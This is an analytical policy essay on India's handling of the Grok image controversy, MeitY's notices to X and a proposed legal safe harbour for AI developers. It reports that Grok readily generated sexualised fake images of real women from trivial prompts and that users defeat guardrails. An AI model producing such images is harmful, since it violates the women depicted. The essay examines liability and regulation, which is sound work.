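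The notice warned that X could lose its Section 79 protection. It also threatened "strict legal consequences against your platform, its responsible officers and the users", according to IANS's *Centre cracks down on X over AI-driven obscene, nude & indecent content*. Some of the threatened penalties did not depend on safe harbour. The Wire reported that a platform that knew of certain offences and did not report them could be prosecuted separately under the code of criminal procedure.

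X said in a statement carried by LexisNexis that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X would also have to hold users responsible in court to claim that the images were third-party information.

MeitY gave X two more days, and X replied on 7 January. Sinha writes that the long reply described X's content policies, but the government said it lacked details of the action taken over Grok and of future safeguards. By 11 January X had taken down the flagged content, deleted 600 accounts and promised stronger measures, according to government sources in Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026).

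No court had ruled that X had immunity for Grok's images. The Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*, published soon afterwards, says that X "retains its legal immunity under Section 79", which is true in the sense that nothing had changed. A court would decide whether X has immunity only if someone sued or prosecuted it over a particular image, and the court could disagree with MeitY about X's due diligence.

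The threat seems to have worked fairly well without court action. X removed content and accounts within nine days, although public anger and the risk of prosecution probably contributed. It worked less well on Grok itself, because MeitY got assurances about the model but, as far as published accounts show, no detailed explanation of its guardrails. Tech Policy Press criticised the ministry for relying almost entirely on intermediary law and not opening a dedicated inquiry into Grok as an AI system. Under Rule 3(3), intermediaries that offer such tools now have an ongoing duty to do part of what MeitY demanded in its letter.

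### Changes that were still pending in late 2026

According to the Supreme Court Observer, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, argued during the Grok dispute that MeitY has no power under the Act or the rules to issue general compliance directions or advisories. In spring 2026, MeitY proposed a rule that would address this objection by requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, clarifications and codes of practice. Under that rule, an AI provider could risk its safe harbour by ignoring a document that never went through the rule-making procedure.

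MeitY had not adopted the proposal by 22 August, when an official said the ministry might introduce that rule separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have done so by early December, when it was still issuing advisories.

Outlook Business reported in July that the government was also reviewing whether AI companies should have safe harbour under a proposed AI law. According to Business Standard, the separate plan to withdraw blanket protection from social networks was at a preliminary stage in November and would need an amendment to the IT Act. Officials also wanted to let victims of deepfakes ask platforms directly for removal, and one said that most such removals currently require a police complaint or a court order. That seems inconsistent with the two-hour rule, which already lets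 victims complain directly to the platform about nudity, impersonation or morphed images.

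## Bal's proposals and the objections to them

Bal's main proposal, made in a press comment during the Grok row, is a safe harbour for AI developers similar to the one that protects intermediaries. DESIblitz quotes her as saying the framework "could borrow from the end-user license agreements", codes of conduct and content policies that some companies had already written for their language models.

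The comment probably first appeared in The Indian Express in March 2025, though DESIblitz does not credit an earlier report. Vajiram & Ravi's *The Grok Controversy* (2025), a digest for Indian civil service exam candidates, describes the same proposal on 22 March and lists two Indian Express reports among its sources. It credits the idea to unnamed experts and adds that developers would have to follow due diligence measures to get the protection.

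In April Bal put the idea more cautiously, writing in ThePrint that cases where sophisticated users bypass guardrails "may warrant regulatory concession and provision of safe harbour". This version is also narrower, because it covers deliberate misuse rather than everything a model gets wrong. She does not appear to have published a more detailed version since.

### Company policies as legal conditions

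The documents Bal has in mind set out what an AI company allows its users to do. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) collects the policies of 30 developers and treats them as legally binding restrictions on the use of a model. Developers often ban particular categories of content through their terms of service. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect less than three months before Bal's comment, applied to consumers, developers and businesses, and xAI could suspend or close the account of anyone who broke it.

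Bal does not explain how a private contract would become a condition of immunity. Parliament could, for example, protect a developer that publishes a policy against unlawful content, builds guardrails to match it and acts against users who break it. A developer sued over an unlawful answer would produce the policy and its enforcement records, and the court would dismiss the claim if they showed that the developer had met these conditions. This would need legislation, because Section 79 covers only third-party information and MeitY cannot use its rules to widen the Act.

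Rule 3(1)(b) lists the content that intermediaries must try to keep off their services, but Bal does not say who would write the equivalent list for developers. If each developer wrote its own, it could reduce its legal duties by deleting a line from its policy. xAI told users that its policies "will evolve over time", which is normal for a contract but would be odd for a condition of legal immunity.

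Companies also use their terms to protect themselves. An opinion piece on the January 2026 Grok images in The Quint, a news site, points to X's terms of service, which make content the "sole responsibility" of whoever "posted, generated, inputted, or created" it. This suggests that the user who prompted Grok is responsible for the picture. The article argues that X should not get safe harbour because its AI service publishes the images itself. Bal does not endorse terms like X's, but if a safe harbour took its conditions from such terms without a legal minimum, companies could get immunity on conditions they had chosen.

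Somebody would also have to check whether a developer kept to its policy. A claimant can read the published text but cannot see how often the guardrails fail or how many accounts the company has closed. A February 2026 report by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas instead bases safe harbour on certification. If the certifier were independent of the developer, this would deal with both the problem of developers writing their own standards and the need to check compliance. But small firms would be least able to afford certification, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes its model or users find new ways around its guardrails.

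Bal also leaves open what a victim could recover. Closing a user's account may let the developer prevent further harm, but it does not compensate the shopkeeper whom the chatbot falsely accused of fraud. Under a safe harbour modelled on Section 79, the shopkeeper could recover damages only from the man who asked the question and passed on the answer.

This all-or-nothing result fits poorly with Bal's view that developers have moderate control and share responsibility with platforms and users. If liability were proportional to control, as the Calcutta High Court has suggested, the shopkeeper would have at least a partial claim against the company. Parliament could also bar damages but let her demand that the company stop its model from repeating the accusation.

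### Users who defeat guardrails

Bal argues for a safe harbour on the grounds that guardrails are hard to perfect. She told the press that, according to the research literature, it is "much easier to attack a generative AI service" than to guard against such attacks. According to DESIblitz, Microsoft has given a similar warning. A company that takes care can therefore still fail to stop a determined user.

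In her BasisPoint Insight article, Bal warns that ignoring the user's role could lead to "nuisance laws", which hold companies liable even when users deliberately try to get harmful responses. She objects that such laws would hold companies responsible for conduct they could not reasonably prevent. She does not seem to mean the tort of nuisance, which mostly concerns interference with land.

This argument is strong when a user has worked hard to defeat a serious guardrail. The user intended the harm, and a victim can sue him. Making the company pay as well would give it a reason to improve its guardrails only if better ones were available at a reasonable cost.

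The argument is much weaker when the guardrails are poor. Just Security, an American law and policy site, objects to treating Grok's fake images of real women as misuse by individuals. It argues that when a model readily produces unlawful images from trivial prompts, removing the images and punishing the user "misses the point", because the capability is itself part of the violation. The problem is worse because, as Bar & Bench's *Pushing the limits of free speech in the age of Grok* points out, a single prompt can generate innumerable realistic images with little cost or skill.

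Bal could accept much of this objection, since a user who gets an unlawful image with an ordinary request has not bypassed any guardrails. Under her reasoning, safe harbour would depend on the quality of the guardrails. A court would have to assess how much effort the user needed to defeat them, and a published content policy would be little evidence of that.

Another approach considers whether the service itself made the output public. *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that a service should be responsible for images its chatbot generates and posts publicly. It distinguishes this from a user making content with a tool and then choosing whether to distribute it. The same article opposes weakening Section 230, the American safe harbour law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

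Rohit Kumar, founding partner of the policy firm The Quantum Hub, raised a similar concern during the 2025 row. He told the press that the biggest issue was Grok's integration with X, which let it publish directly to a social network, where content could spread unchecked and perhaps cause a riot. On this view, Grok could deserve less protection for a public reply than for the same words in a private chat. Bal also considers public dissemination relevant, but she does not make it a condition of the safe harbour she proposes.

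Bal's argument from misuse does not cover cases where nobody tried to defeat a guardrail. If the man had only asked who owned the corner shop and the chatbot had added the false accusation, the argument would give no reason to protect the company. A safe harbour for such errors would need a different justification, perhaps that developers cannot foresee individual answers or that the cost of claims would keep useful products off the market.

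### Judgment after the fact

Bal thinks that in many situations, evaluation after the event, often by courts, may work better than rules made in advance. She again points to context, since hate speech that is unacceptable in a public forum might belong in a novel or screenplay. A rule that stopped a model from ever producing it would also stop a novelist from using the model to write it, whereas a court could look at how the writer used it in the finished work.

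Bal accepts some advance rules. She wants guidelines that allow for different uses and are proportionate to the risk, and she warns against "homogenising" AI regulation because the models and their uses vary so much.

Pranesh Prakash, co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, gave a related reason for restraint. He worried that companies would start censoring lawful speech just because governments objected to it. A company would have better grounds for resisting such pressure if a court first had to find the speech unlawful, as Bal wants.

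But courts are slow, as *Visaka* showed, and an intimate image can spread widely in an afternoon. The hate speech example also doesn't apply to every kind of content. No literary purpose would make it acceptable to generate realistic sexual images of a real woman without her consent. An advance ban makes sense for such images, and the February 2026 amendment already requires intermediaries to take measures against them. A ban is consistent with Bal's principle that rules should fit the context, but it gives courts a smaller role than she prefers.

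Deshpande and Anam make a broader objection in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle* (Tech Policy Press, January 2026). They reject the idea that regulation strangles innovation. They argue that this belief leads to light-touch regulation and to codes that industry runs without oversight, an approach that "results in episodes such as the Grok incident". They point out that India has no clear legal framework requiring testing before release, built-in safety and consent guardrails, or independent oversight of high-risk generative AI tools.

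Bal is open to this criticism because she warns that reactive policies "risk stifling innovation" and wants to borrow from companies' own policies. But light-touch regulation does not fully explain the Grok images. DSK Legal notes that the UK, Brazil, Malaysia and the European Union also had to respond to them, and the EU regulates both AI and online platforms more heavily than India does. The objection is stronger as a point about timing. India imposed no general duty to test such a tool before release, so MeitY stepped in only after users had made the images and X had published them.

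Kumar's alternative is to regulate how developers prepare their models. Like Bal, he thinks policing a chatbot's outputs directly is the wrong approach. He would require developers to assess risks, be more open about their training data, and carry out stress tests and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

His duties are compatible with Bal's safe harbour, because Parliament could make the tests a condition of immunity. Passing them would be better evidence of care than having a content policy. The tests would also apply to the shopkeeper's case, since a developer can measure how often its model invents accusations about people even when nobody is trying to misuse it.

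Bal's safe harbour is in some tension with her preference for courts. Immunity ends many cases before a judge considers whether the content was unlawful, so courts would have fewer chances to work out how context matters. Judges would still decide whether the developer had met the conditions for immunity, and they could consider context then if Parliament wrote those conditions in general terms, such as "reasonable guardrails".

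### The March 2024 advisory

Bal's main example of a bad advance rule is an advisory of 1 March 2024, in which MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The industry objected strongly, and MeitY withdrew the advisory on 15 March. Bal's ThePrint article misdates the advisory to 2023, but her BasisPoint Insight article correctly places it in the year before she was writing.

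Her most interesting objection is to the word "unreliable". Nobody can predict exactly what a generative model will produce, so in that sense all such models are unreliable and would need permission. It is also hard to see how an official could assess a model's answers in advance. Bal adds that the requirement would have covered harmless systems, such as customer service bots on food delivery apps. She describes the advisory as an attempt to license all AI systems. Its wording was narrower, but it could have had nearly that effect for generative AI.

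She also notes concerns about whether MeitY could lawfully issue and enforce such a broad advisory. At the time, no rule made safe harbour depend on obeying MeitY's directions, and platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. MeitY proposed to change this on 30 March 2026 (ThePrint, 2026). If the proposed rule had been in force two years earlier, an intermediary that launched an unreliable model without permission might have risked its immunity.

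Tech Observer reported that SFLC.in objected to the draft and warned of "censorship by proxy", in which platforms remove lawful content to avoid losing their protection.

Bal's safe harbour could have the same problem, depending on who sets its conditions. If developers write them, the standard may be too low. If MeitY can rewrite them by advisory, developers may try to stay on good terms with the ministry by making their models refuse lawful requests. Parliament could reduce both risks by putting the main conditions in the Act and leaving only technical details to rules.

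### Small firms

Bal complains that policymakers often focus on a few prominent companies, and asks them to consider the "whole of ecosystem". She argues that smaller firms may lack the resources to meet complex compliance requirements. She mentions that the government had received 200 applications from AI startups, but does not say what they had applied for.

Her proposal has an advantage for startups, which can adapt an existing content policy cheaply, whereas risk assessments, red-teaming and certification all need money and skilled staff. But the policy will not prevent much harm unless the startup also pays for guardrails and enforcement. The harm from a small firm may also be just as serious, since a false accusation from a startup's chatbot can drive away as many of the shopkeeper's customers as one from Google's. Bal's principle of proportionality to risk therefore seems a better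 basis for lighter duties than size alone.

It is also unclear whether the immunity would cover deployers. DESIblitz says the proposal is for AI developers, but Bal's own term is "AI companies", which could include both. If only developers had immunity, a claimant would instead sue the small business that built its chatbot on another company's model, which would defeat Bal's aim of protecting such firms.

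### The government's review of safe harbour

According to Outlook Business, officials preparing the proposed AI law were reviewing immunity for AI companies in July 2026 and looking for gaps in the IT Act and the existing AI guidelines, including on the liability of companies that develop advanced models. They were also considering regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test AI applications under supervision. These might help the small firms Bal worries about. Outlook Business asks whether AI companies should "continue" to have the same protection as intermediaries, although no court has finally decided that they have it.

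Manish Mohta, founder of Learningspiral.ai, told the magazine that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties". His position is close to Bal's account of shared responsibility, but it would reduce a developer's liability without removing it.

A senior official discussing the separate plan for social networks told Business Standard in November that a platform that uses algorithms to rank, promote or suppress posts is "no longer just a pipeline" and has an active role in what happens to them. Only messaging services that do not interfere with users' messages would keep the blanket protection. The ministry was also studying whether platforms should give advance notice of major product changes, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*.

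The official was talking about social networks, but the reasoning also counts against Bal's proposal. If a platform can lose blanket protection for ranking someone else's post, it is harder to justify protecting a company whose model writes the post. Bal's best answer would be that her safe harbour rests on the difficulty of preventing misuse, not on the developer being passive. A government that accepted this could restrict Section 79 for social networks and still give developers limited immunity in the AI law.

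The government had made no final decision by 7 November, when *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms* (Raj, 2026) described the review. The idea had some political support. On 19 November, in *Social media users also need a safe harbour*, Vinay Sahasrabuddhe (2026), a former member of Parliament from the ruling BJP, called for India to revisit a protection that dates from the era of bulletin boards.

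In its statement of 6 November on the review, SFLC.in noted that the discussions also covered greater regulatory oversight of social media platforms. The group warned that under the spring draft, platforms would remove lawful posts to protect their immunity. A platform with no immunity would have even more reason to remove a disputed post, because it could be liable for the post from the moment its algorithm recommended it.
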